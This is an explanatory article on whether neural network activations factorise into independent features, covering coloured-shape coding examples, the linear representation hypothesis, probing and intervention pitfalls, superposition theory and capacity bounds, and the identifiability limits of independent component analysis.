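# Whether neural network representations factorise into independently varying features

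## What it means for a representation to factorise

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a picture or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit has an activation, a number that depends on the input. The activations of a layer with *d* units form a vector **h**, which is a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A picture of a red circle and a picture of a green star produce different points in this space. Anything later layers compute from this layer depends only on the point's position.

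A direction in activation space is a fixed proportion in which units change together. It may lie along the axis of a single unit or involve hundreds of units. A subspace is the set of points that can be reached from the origin by moving along one or more directions, such as a line or a plane.

Colour and shape are *factors*, properties that can take different values. A network might devote one component of **h** to colour and another to shape, so that its state for a red circle is a red component plus a circle component. Such a component, whether a direction or a subspace, is a *feature*, and a code built this way is a *factorised code*. Or the network might have one state for red circles and another for red squares, with no shared part that belongs to redness. That is a *joint code*. (Many papers also use "feature" for the property out in the world. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025),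 in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe this as running together a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, with its content, which is what it represents.)

Whether a representation factorises matters a good deal to anyone trying to understand a network. Ten factors with four values each make more than a million combinations, but a researcher can hope to catalogue the 40 individual values.

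### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate the kinds of code neurons might use. Four colours (red, green, blue, black) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star) make sixteen pairs, and each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

A *linear readout* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. One unit in the next layer does roughly this, so what a linear readout can select from a code shows what the network can extract in a single step. Sixteen pairs can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets, counting the empty one.

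A network could represent sixteen colour-shape pairs with sixteen units, one per pair. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this use of one computing element per entity a local representation. A linear readout can select any set of pairs by giving their units a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. For example, it can fire for black circles and blue triangles but not for black triangles or blue circles. However, the representations of different pairs have nothing in common, so the red circle is exactly as far from the red square as it is from the green star. If green stars never appear in training, their unit never fires, and learning never adjusts the weights that lead out of it.

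Now use eight units, one per colour and one per shape. Every object switches on two of them, and the state is a sum:

$$h(\text{colour}, \text{shape}) = u_{\text{colour}} + v_{\text{shape}}$$

A readout can select everything red by weighting the red unit. It can select only red circles with a weight of 1 on "red", 1 on "circle" and a threshold of 1.5. It cannot select both black circles and blue triangles without also selecting black triangles or blue circles. The totals for the black circle and the blue triangle add up to black + circle + blue + triangle, as do the totals for the black triangle and the blue circle, so the first two cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR). Ruling out every set that contains it leaves 6,902 of the 65,536 sets. But the green star has a sensible code before anyone has seen one,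 and whatever the next layer has learned about green and about stars applies to it.

At least four binary units are needed to give each of the sixteen pairs its own pattern. Suppose we assign the patterns to the pairs at random. A linear readout can then select 1,882 sets of pairs, but which sets these are depends on chance. A colour is usually not among them. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four patterns for the red objects, only 88, or about one in twenty, let a linear readout separate red from everything else. An unseen green star would get whatever pattern was left over, and any resemblance between that pattern and those of other pairs would be meaningless.

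This code is joint because of how it assigns patterns to pairs of colour and shape, not because it has only four units. If two of the units encoded colour (red 00, green 01, blue 10, black 11) and the other two encoded shape, the code would use the same sixteen patterns but would be factorised. Each colour would sit at a corner of a square, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three.

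| Code | Sets a linear readout can select | Can it select one colour? | Code for an unseen pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 units, one per pair | 65,536 | Always | Unrelated to all the others |
| 8 units, one per colour and shape | 6,902 | Always | Known colour plus known shape |
| 4 units, random patterns | 1,882 | About one time in twenty | Arbitrary |
| 4 units, two per factor | 1,882 | Always | Known colour plus known shape |

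### Composition and superposition

Thorpe's names for his codes suggest a scale, from "local" (the 16-unit code) through "semi-local" (the 8-unit code) and "semi-distributed" to "highly distributed" (the 4-unit code with one pattern per pair). Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, argued that "local" and "distributed" describe neural coding strategies poorly and called for a better taxonomy. Olah (2023) offered one in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that reuses Thorpe's shapes and argues that "distributed" covers two competing strategies.

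In *composition*, the network represents an object by combining features that can each vary, as the 8-unit code does. In *superposition*, a space holds more features than it has dimensions because their patterns overlap. The randomly assigned 4-unit code is an extreme case, with sixteen features (one for each pair) in four dimensions. So when Thorpe's series moves from eight units to four, the patterns begin to overlap and, at the same time, the features change from colours and shapes back to whole pairs.

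Olah argues by counting that the strategies compete. A set of *m* binary units has 2ᵐ patterns (he speaks of exponential "volume"). If *n* features can each be present or absent in any combination, there are 2ⁿ situations, and each needs its own pattern, so *n* can be no larger than *m*. If the features never occur together, there are only *n* situations, and *n* can be as large as 2ᵐ, though retrieving the features then takes a nonlinear step. Four units can therefore hold four freely combining yes-or-no features or sixteen mutually exclusive ones. People often credit distributed codes both with generalising to new cases and with storing more features than there are neurons. If Olah is right, those benefits come from different strategies, and increasing one reduces the other.

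The argument is strict only for binary units. A real-valued activation could in principle hold any amount of information, so in ordinary networks the limit must come from noise and from how simply the next layer can read the code. Intermediate codes are also possible when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Most combinations of features then never occur, so the unused patterns can represent more features. In Thorpe's semi-distributed code, for example, units A and B firing together mean green, D and E together mean square, and each unit takes part in several such patterns. A later layer can read overlapping directions with tolerable error as long as few are active together.

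### Why rotation changes nothing

The 8-unit code has a unit for red, but a factorised code does not need one. In a code with two units, one for "red" and one for "circle", red is (1, 0), circle is (0, 1) and a red circle is (1, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves red to (0.71, 0.71), circle to (−0.71, 0.71) and the red circle to (0, 1.41). Both units now respond to both properties, so someone recording from one unit at a time would find no unit for red. Yet the red circle is still the sum of red and circle, the two directions are still at right angles, and a readout rotated by the same angle selects the same things as before. Olah calls this a "trivial" sense of "distributed" and sets it aside, because the geometry is the same.

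Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which changes of coordinates preserve an additive code. Replacing **h** with A**h** + **t**, where A is any invertible matrix and **t** any fixed shift, changes every feature direction by the same matrix but leaves the amount of each feature unchanged. An additive code therefore survives stretching and skewing as well as rotation, although the angles between feature directions can change. So the claim that a network adds a colour component to a shape component holds in more coordinate systems than the claim that it keeps them at right angles, which holds only for a particular choice of coordinates, up to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. Shuffling the sixteen patterns of the orderly 4-unit code does destroy the factorisation, and in general no matrix can carry out such a shuffle.

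### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who look for features inside trained networks usually start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022. In one formula, which Yao and colleagues give for the version that allows superposition:

$$h = b + \sum_i x_i w_i$$

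Here *b* is a constant offset, *wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *xᵢ* is how strongly that feature is present. In the 8-unit code, the *wᵢ* are the axes of the eight units and every *xᵢ* is 0 or 1.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and say whether they mean that a linear map can recover the feature or that the network's later computation uses it.

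The formula alone does not imply factorisation. The 16-unit code satisfies it, with sixteen features called "red circle", "red square" and so on. So does the random 4-unit code, if each pattern counts as its own direction and exactly one *xᵢ* equals 1 at a time. Any code for a finite list of stimuli satisfies the formula if the list of features may be as long as the list of stimuli. A code is factorised when the features in the sum stand for colours and shapes, and the same red component appears whatever the shape. Factorisation does not imply the formula either. A network could represent hue in a separate plane, with the hues arranged around a circle. Colour would then have its own component, but each hue would not have its own independent direction.

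### What a probe for red can show

Researchers usually find features with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A linear probe is a linear readout whose weights are learned from labelled examples.

A probe trained to detect red in the 16-unit code will put positive weight on the four units for red objects and score perfectly. Olah uses this case to show that a successful probe does not establish a feature, since the code has units for red circles and red squares, and it seems wrong to say that it also has a "red" feature. The labels supplied the grouping of those four units. Training the probe on fifteen pairs and holding back the red star shows the difference between the codes. In the 8-unit code the probe will normally get the red star right, because the weight it learned is on the red unit. In the 16-unit code the red star's unit was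 inactive throughout training, so the probe has learned nothing about it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, makes the same distinction in general terms. Weak decodability means that a probe works on more data of the kind it was trained on, and strong decodability means that the same probe, without retraining, still works after the experimenter has changed the relevant part of the input.

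More powerful probes make the problem worse. A nonlinear probe with enough capacity can learn to predict the colour from the random 4-unit code by memorising sixteen patterns. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) cites the standard precaution, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, of comparing the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task, where the labels are arbitrary and any success must come from the probe itself.

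A failed test is also ambiguous, because the network may have factorised its input into features other than the ones tested. Lee and colleagues describe such a case in a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers probed instead for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A stone is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if neither is true, and a weighted sum of those two features cannot separate these cases from the rest.

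A probe can detect a feature correctly without pointing in that feature's direction. Suppose the directions for two features are 10 degrees apart. A probe that responds to the first but not the second must be perpendicular to the second, so it is at least 80 degrees from the first. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a probe's direction can be nearly orthogonal to that of the feature it detects, but that the two must nearly align if neither vector can be much longer than 1.

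A representation can also encode a feature that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one unit that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The enlarged model behaves exactly like the original, yet a probe would read gender from the new unit without error.

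The natural remedy is to copy a component of the activations from one run of the network into another and watch the output. Sutter and colleagues show that this kind of intervention can mislead too. A search for the right component may settle on a direction halfway between the idle gender unit and the direction that controls verb number. Copying along that direction makes a difference in gender alter the number signal, so replacing "man" with "woman" changes "is" to "are". The experiment then appears to reveal a mechanism linking gender to verb number, which the model does not have. They also found such "parasite features" in trained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Interventions are still better evidence than probes, but a high success rate on the intended change is not enough to establish that the model has the mechanism.

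### Three senses of independence

Calling features "independent" conflates three conditions. Factors are *statistically* independent when their values are uncorrelated in the data. They are *geometrically* independent when their components lie in separate subspaces of activation space and add together. They are *causally* independent when changing one component does not disturb how the network uses the others.

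Features can be statistically independent without being geometrically independent. If a network is shown all sixteen coloured shapes equally often, colour and shape are uncorrelated, but the network could still use the 16-unit code or the random 4-unit code.

Geometric independence can also hold where statistical independence fails. If most red things in the data are circles, the 8-unit code still has separate red and circle units, but they often fire together. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found this in small transformers. They generated training sequences from five hidden processes in a chain, where the output of each influenced the ones after it, so their states varied together. The transformers still represented each process in its own orthogonal subspace. The processes did satisfy a weaker, conditional independence: given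 the symbols already observed, one could track each process separately without losing information.

Correlation limits what an experimenter can find out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, observe that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other stays the same. If every red thing in the data is a circle and every circle is red, "red" and "circle" describe the same examples, and an experimenter can't use that data to separate them.

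Two components can be geometrically independent without being causally independent. For example, many networks rescale the whole activation vector to a fixed length before passing it to the next layer. Suppose the colour component has size 3 and the shape component has size 4, at right angles. The vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives a shape component of 0.8. If the colour component is doubled before rescaling, the rescaled shape component falls to 0.55, even though its original size is still 4.

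Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, looked for such a gap in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and extracted features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Most features predicted only one of the four properties, so the properties looked well separated by correlational measures. The researchers then raised the best feature for a property and measured how the other properties changed. Raising two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the features did not interact. Yet raising a single feature often shifted several properties. On average, the intended shift was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the size of all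 the unintended shifts combined.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because the total adds up the effects on seven to nine other values, and a ratio of 0.5 would mean that the typical side effect was about a quarter of the intended one. The intervention was also extreme, setting each feature to five times the highest activation seen in training. And each property was spread over roughly ten features, but the experimenters changed only one. Still, neither the correlational scores nor the near-perfect additivity had indicated side effects on this scale.

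## How more features than dimensions share one space

A space with *d* dimensions can have at most *d* directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If a layer represents more than *d* features as directions, some of those directions can't be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Whether such a representation still counts as factorised depends on how much harm this interference does.

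Suppose a layer has *d* units and represents *n* features. If **f** lists the features' strengths and the columns of a matrix *W* are their directions, the sum in the linear representation hypothesis (leaving out the constant offset) becomes

$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

The simplest linear readout for feature *i* uses the entries of *wᵢ* as its weights. Its total is the inner product of *wᵢ* and **h**:

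$$w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The term before the sum is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature adds its strength times its overlap with feature *i* to the interference. The matrix *WᵀW* holds all these inner products, with the signal strengths on the diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else.

No arrangement can bring all the overlaps to zero when *n* is larger than *d*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the classical bound that, for directions of length 1, the squares of the overlaps add up to at least *n*(*n* − *d*)/*d*. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.03. One active feature then shifts the reading of another by about 3 per cent of its own strength, which a later layer can easily filter out. When several hundred features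 are active, their combined shift can be too large to filter out.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest possible case in full. To illustrate, suppose a network must record whether a picture contains a cat and whether it contains a piano, but has a single unit for both. Each appears with probability *p*, independently of the other. A cat raises the unit's value by 1 and a piano lowers it by 1, so *h* = cat − piano.

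A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here ReLU(*h*) is the readout for cats and ReLU(−*h*) is the readout for pianos. The table compares these readouts with the best linear readout when *p* is 0.1.

| Picture | Probability | *h* | ReLU readout: cat, piano | Best linear readout: cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
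| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| Cat only | 0.09 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6 |
| Piano only | 0.09 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.4 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only when a cat and a piano are both present. R² is the share of a feature's variance that a readout accounts for. For the ReLU readout, it equals 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.89 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. The best linear readout has an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare cats and pianos are, because half the variance of *h* comes from pianos and no choice of weight and offset can remove it. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the next layer could recover almost perfectly.

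Is sharing worth it? The network could instead give the unit to cats and always answer "no piano", with an expected squared error of *p*. The shared unit has an expected error of 2*p*², which is smaller whenever *p* is below one half. (If the network may answer with the average frequency of pianos instead of "no", the threshold drops to one third.)

But a picture of a cat on a piano now produces the same state as a picture with neither, so no decoder can tell them apart.

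Less information is lost in a space with more dimensions. Three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has an overlap of −½. If one feature is active at strength 1, the other two readings are −½, and the ReLU turns both into zero. If two are active, their readings are ½ and the third is −1, so the readout picks the right features at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the state is the same as when none are active. The other six on-off patterns each produce a different state.

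### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find codes like these. They generated artificial data in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the features through a narrower layer and reproduce them:

$$\hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W f + b)$$

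Here *b* is a learned offset, or bias, for each feature. The loss was the squared error, with some features weighted more heavily than others. Because the researchers had made the features themselves, they could see from *W* what the network did with each one.

With 20 features and five hidden units, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when most features were active at once. As the features became sparser, it fit in more of them, starting with the less important ones. It first stored features in opposed pairs, as in the cat-and-piano code, and later in more crowded arrangements.

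When features are very rare, nearly every input has at most one active feature. If one is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference without weakening the signal. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it weakens the signal a little. In the linear version, nothing removes interference, so the added error always outweighs the benefit of representing more features than dimensions.

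With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the number of dimensions per learned feature fell unevenly as the features became sparser, with plateaus at 1 and at ½, the value for opposed pairs. The features also formed triangles (three features in two dimensions), tetrahedra (four in three), pentagons (five in two) and square antiprisms (eight in three). These groups occupied subspaces at right angles to one another, so a feature interfered only with others in its own group. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) builds a general theory of feature geometry around the idea that features interfere only where they share a subspace.

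Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a product of their toy model. They seem to have been right, since Shi and colleagues report that a model with a different activation function tends to form one large overlapping block instead.

Later theory studies larger networks, where average behaviour matters more than the shapes that features form. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. All the features were equally important and equally frequent, yet narrow layers represented some at nearly full strength and left out the others. Wider layers represented more features, until all were included. The width needed to include them all grows with *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the average number active. Here that expression equals about 265, which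 must be multiplied by an unspecified constant to give the width. Well below that width, widening the layer barely changes the loss. Well above it, the loss falls in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the layer width, but grows roughly with the square of *k*, so doubling the number of active features makes the loss about four times as large.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) adds proofs for networks that replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, which also shrinks small interference relative to the signal. If the features don't overlap, the network can reduce its loss by at most an amount proportional to *d*. With overlap and a cube, the reduction can be proportional to *d*³, provided each feature is active in fewer than about one in *d*³ inputs, or one in a thousand for a ten-unit layer.

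### How wide the layer must be

The number of features that fit in a layer depends on how they have to be read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates the claim that the state is a sum of feature directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover each feature from it. Researchers often conflate the two, but the second requires a much wider layer for the same number of features.

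Suppose that at most *k* features are active at once, and that a fixed set of linear readouts must recover every possible combination of them to within a given error. The required width lies between (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) and *k*² log *n*, up to constants that depend on the permitted error. *Sparse optimisation* needs a width of only about *k* log(*n*/*k*). It searches all the lists of feature strengths that could have produced **h** for the one with the smallest total, rather than reading each feature separately. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, and it requires suitable feature directions, such as random ones.

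The squared term is the number of *active* features, *k*. The total number of features enters only through a logarithm, so for a fixed *k* it can grow exponentially with the width. The table uses natural logarithms and omits the formulas' constants, so its figures are meaningful only in comparison with others in the same row.

| Readout | Formula | 10 active of a million | 10 active of a billion | 100 active of a million |
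| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, every combination | *k*² log *n* | 1,400 | 2,100 | 140,000 |
| Linear, with high probability | *k* log *n* | 140 | 210 | 1,400 |
| Sparse optimisation, every combination | *k* log(*n*/*k*) | 120 | 180 | 920 |

Multiplying the number of features by a thousand increases the required width by about 50%. Multiplying the number of active features by ten increases it eightfold when the features are recovered by sparse optimisation, and a hundredfold when they are recovered by linear readouts that must never fail.

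A rough argument explains the square. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*. In the worst case, all *k* active features shift a reading the same way and the interference reaches *k*/√*d*, so keeping it below a fixed error requires a width proportional to *k*². In a typical combination, some features raise the reading and others lower it, so the total is closer to √*k*/√*d* and a width proportional to *k* is enough.

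Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a version of the typical case, the middle row of the table. For any one set of *k* active features, linear readouts succeed with high probability over a random draw of the feature directions. This is much weaker than a guarantee for every set in a particular network, since a few sets may fail. Such failures matter if someone deliberately searches for them. Elhage and colleagues constructed small disturbances to the input that exploited the overlaps, and as superposition formed, their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to them.

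*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also proves that giving each linear readout a bias and a nonlinear activation hardly reduces the width needed. This bound requires the readouts to succeed on every combination of features. The ReLU was decisive in the cat-and-piano unit because that readout only had to do well on average, and it failed whenever both features were active.

Decoding features by sparse optimisation takes many steps, but the next layer of a network has only one. Vompa points out that transformers can spread these steps over several layers. A network could therefore pack its features more tightly than any single linear readout can decode.

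### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent in the data, although the discussion so far has treated them as if they were. For example, "Christmas" and "December" tend to appear in the same text. Elhage and colleagues tested small sets of correlated features. When the network had enough room, it put correlated features at right angles. With less room it placed them side by side, and with less still it merged them into a single direction for what they had in common. It tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together, since interference between them does no harm.

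Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with real text. They took 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, recorded which of 10,000 common words each contained, and trained the ReLU model to pass these lists through a few hundred to a thousand units. The overlaps between the learned directions reflected how often words appeared together. For example, January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Although these directions overlapped, a purely linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

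This kind of interference can help. The direction for "December" points partly along the direction for "Christmas", so when a passage contains both words, interference from "December" strengthens the reading for "Christmas". If a passage mentions every month, their contributions nearly cancel, which prevents a false reading for "Christmas". In an extreme case, the readout could recover almost nothing when "Beatles" was presented alone, but in real passages the word's R² was above 0.5 because the surrounding words supplied the signal. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias usually kept its reading at zero.

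Networks kept only the *d* main patterns of co-occurrence mainly when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. The squared weights in such a code add up to *d*. Filtering out interference instead requires a direction of length about 1 for each of the *n* features, which brings the total to roughly *n*. Both strategies can operate in one network. In a model with 800 units, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words and that only a nonlinear readout could recover another 4,073, counting an R² of at least 0.5 as recovery.

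This result is mixed evidence for factorisation. "Beatles" has its own direction, but reading the word depends on the words that usually appear with it, so a passage that mentions the band in an unfamiliar setting may leave no usable trace. A code that relies on familiar context may therefore fail on unusual combinations, which a factorised code ought to handle well. Vompa illustrates this danger with "Christmas in July", an example that follows from the mechanism but is not experimental evidence. Prieto and colleagues also note that interference aligns less well with the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in training.

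Features can form a circle even when they don't tend to occur together, so a circle alone does not show that co-occurrence made them overlap. Prieto and colleagues found circles in networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), where no two numbers occurred together more often than any others. Those networks represented each number by a sine and a cosine because the calculation required them. Two dimensions are enough for these two quantities, so the circle did not require superposition.

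### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute with the features it stores. Suppose a layer receives one feature for red and another for circle, and a later layer depends on whether both are present. A single neuron can compute ReLU(red + circle − 1), which is 1 only if both are. But giving every pair of *n* features its own neuron takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how the same neurons can help detect many different pairs of features. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features and activates when at least two of them are active. To detect whether red and circle are both present, a readout averages all the neurons that receive both. Other active pairs also activate some of these neurons, but only a small minority if few features are active. The number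 of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of features, let alone the number of pairs, even when the incoming features are themselves in superposition.

The guarantee holds only for very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that one of its factors, the eighth power of a logarithm, is about 25 billion for a million features.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover every such pair from a wide enough layer with random weights. A probe that finds "red and circle" in a network may therefore have found something that training never put there and that no later layer uses. They also show that even when a linear probe perfectly separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the next layer may be unable to combine that feature with another if the gap between the two groups is too small.

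Computing features requires a much wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks of fixed depth and limited numerical precision. If only a few features are active at a time, storing *n* of them takes a width proportional to log *n*. An architecture that can be set to compute any chosen list of *n* pairwise combinations needs a width of at least about √(*n* log *n*). For a million features, ignoring constants, these widths are about 14 and 3,700. A network specialised for one list may need less, because the bound applies to architectures that can compute every such list.

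It is less clear whether training discovers such shared computation. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. A later study traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the task. Without the mixing, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. Another follow-up changed the loss to give large errors more weight, and the network then shared neurons across features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

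### A factorised code with a limit

In a superposed code for colours and shapes, switching on "red" adds the same vector whatever else is present, so the code is still factorised. It has many more features than an orthogonal code, but because those features overlap, they can be varied separately only while few are active.

There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten active features from a million, roughly the same as the number of combinations of 178 yes-or-no features that combine freely. So the competition Olah described between composition and superposition is real, but most of it takes place within factorised codes, between having a few features that combine freely and having many features of which only a few are active at once.

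At the far end of that range, where only one feature can be active at a time, the representation no longer factorises. Features can't be combined, so each one represents a whole state, as in the random four-unit code for coloured shapes. But superposition doesn't determine what the features stand for. A network could also superpose features for four colours and four shapes, provided it could still read one colour and one shape at the same time.

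When the number of features *n* exceeds the number of dimensions *d*, some feature directions must overlap, so the features can't all be strictly geometrically independent. They can still be approximately causally independent, because a threshold in the next layer may remove the small interference that one feature causes in the readings of others. The threshold becomes less effective as more features are active at once, and the network may use interference between correlated features instead of avoiding it.

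### What remains a hypothesis

Researchers can be sure that superposition occurs in small networks trained on artificial features, because they can compare the learned directions with the features they put in. They have no known set of features to check against in a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, likewise says only that the toy models showed that superposition occurs in some situations.

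Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as evidence of superposition. Language models have many such neurons, but rotating a perfectly orthogonal code also produces them. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found such neurons in networks with enough units to give every feature its own unit. Learned dictionaries of features are suggestive evidence, but they can yield interpretable features even without superposition.

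Some quantitative evidence comes from how models improve with size. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues (2025), who used the toy model to predict that loss should fall in proportion to 1/*d*, an exponent of 1. In publicly available language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the prediction, but the analysis treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined only the final layer, which converts the model's state into predictions. Vocabularies usually have many more tokens than that layer has dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap there. It remains open whether the intermediate layers also represent more features than they have dimensions. Settling this would require finding more features than a layer has dimensions and showing that their directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover them all.

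## Whether independent factors can be recovered without labels

*Disentanglement* is the attempt to learn, usually without labels, a representation in which each coordinate matches one of the factors that generated the data. If hue and size vary independently in the world, an algorithm might find them by searching for quantities that vary independently in the data. This works for linear mixtures of most kinds of factor, but it fails in general because the same data contain other independent quantities that fit equally well.

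### Factorial codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow and his colleagues proposed a way to find *factorial codes*, which keep all the information in the input and have statistically independent units. Their method was to minimise the sum of the units' entropies, where a unit's entropy, in bits, measures how unpredictable it is. A code that loses no information has a fixed total entropy. The sum of the units' entropies is never below this total, and equals it only when the units are independent.

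In Thorpe's example of coloured shapes, this criterion accepts a random code and rejects a factorised one. If all sixteen colour-shape pairs are equally common, each object carries four bits. The orderly 4-unit code uses two units for colour and two for shape. Each unit is on half the time and carries one bit, so the code is factorial. The random 4-unit code is also factorial, because it uses all sixteen patterns equally often. The 8-unit code is factorised but not factorial. Its units depend on each other, since an object that is red can't also be green, so their entropies add up to about 6.5 bits instead of four.

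### Gaussian factors hide their axes

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) applies the same idea to factors that take continuous values. In its basic form, it assumes that each observation is a weighted sum of hidden factors, as when two microphones each record a mixture of two voices. The aim is to recover each voice from the recordings.

Suppose the hidden factors *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

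$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right)$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the data is a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$y_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Rotation preserves distances, so *y*₁ and *y*₂ have the same density as *z*₁ and *z*₂ and are also independent. A process that starts from *y*, rotates back to *z* and then mixes produces the same observations with the same frequencies, so no amount of data can show whether the observations were generated from *y* or from *z*.

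If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the points fill a square, and after rotation the square stands on a corner. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. When *y*₁ is at its maximum of √2, *y*₂ must be 0, but when *y*₁ is 0, *y*₂ can be anything from −√2 to √2. An algorithm that tries every angle will find independent coordinates only when the sides of the square line up with the axes. This search doesn't determine the order of the factors or their units.

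Factors are *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to order and scale. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives the general result for linear mixtures. Independent non-Gaussian factors are identifiable, but the guarantee fails if two or more factors are Gaussian.

Someone who knows which objects are red can still find the direction for red after the code is rotated. Without labels, they have to find it from the distribution of the codes. If that distribution is rotationally symmetric, it is the same in every direction, so they can't use it to identify the one for red.

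### Nonlinear mixtures

Pixel values depend nonlinearly on factors such as hue and size. When the mixing can be nonlinear, two independent uniform factors, whose joint distribution fills a square, are no easier to recover without labels than two Gaussian factors, whose joint distribution is a round cloud.

Height and weight, for example, are correlated, but each person's weight can be replaced by its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height because the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. Darmois published this construction in 1952. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that nonlinear ICA can't recover the original factors from independence alone, because the construction works from any starting variable. One could start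 with height plus half of weight, take weight percentiles among people with the same total, and get a different pair of independent quantities. Since both pairs are independent, we can't tell from independence which pair, if either, generated the data.

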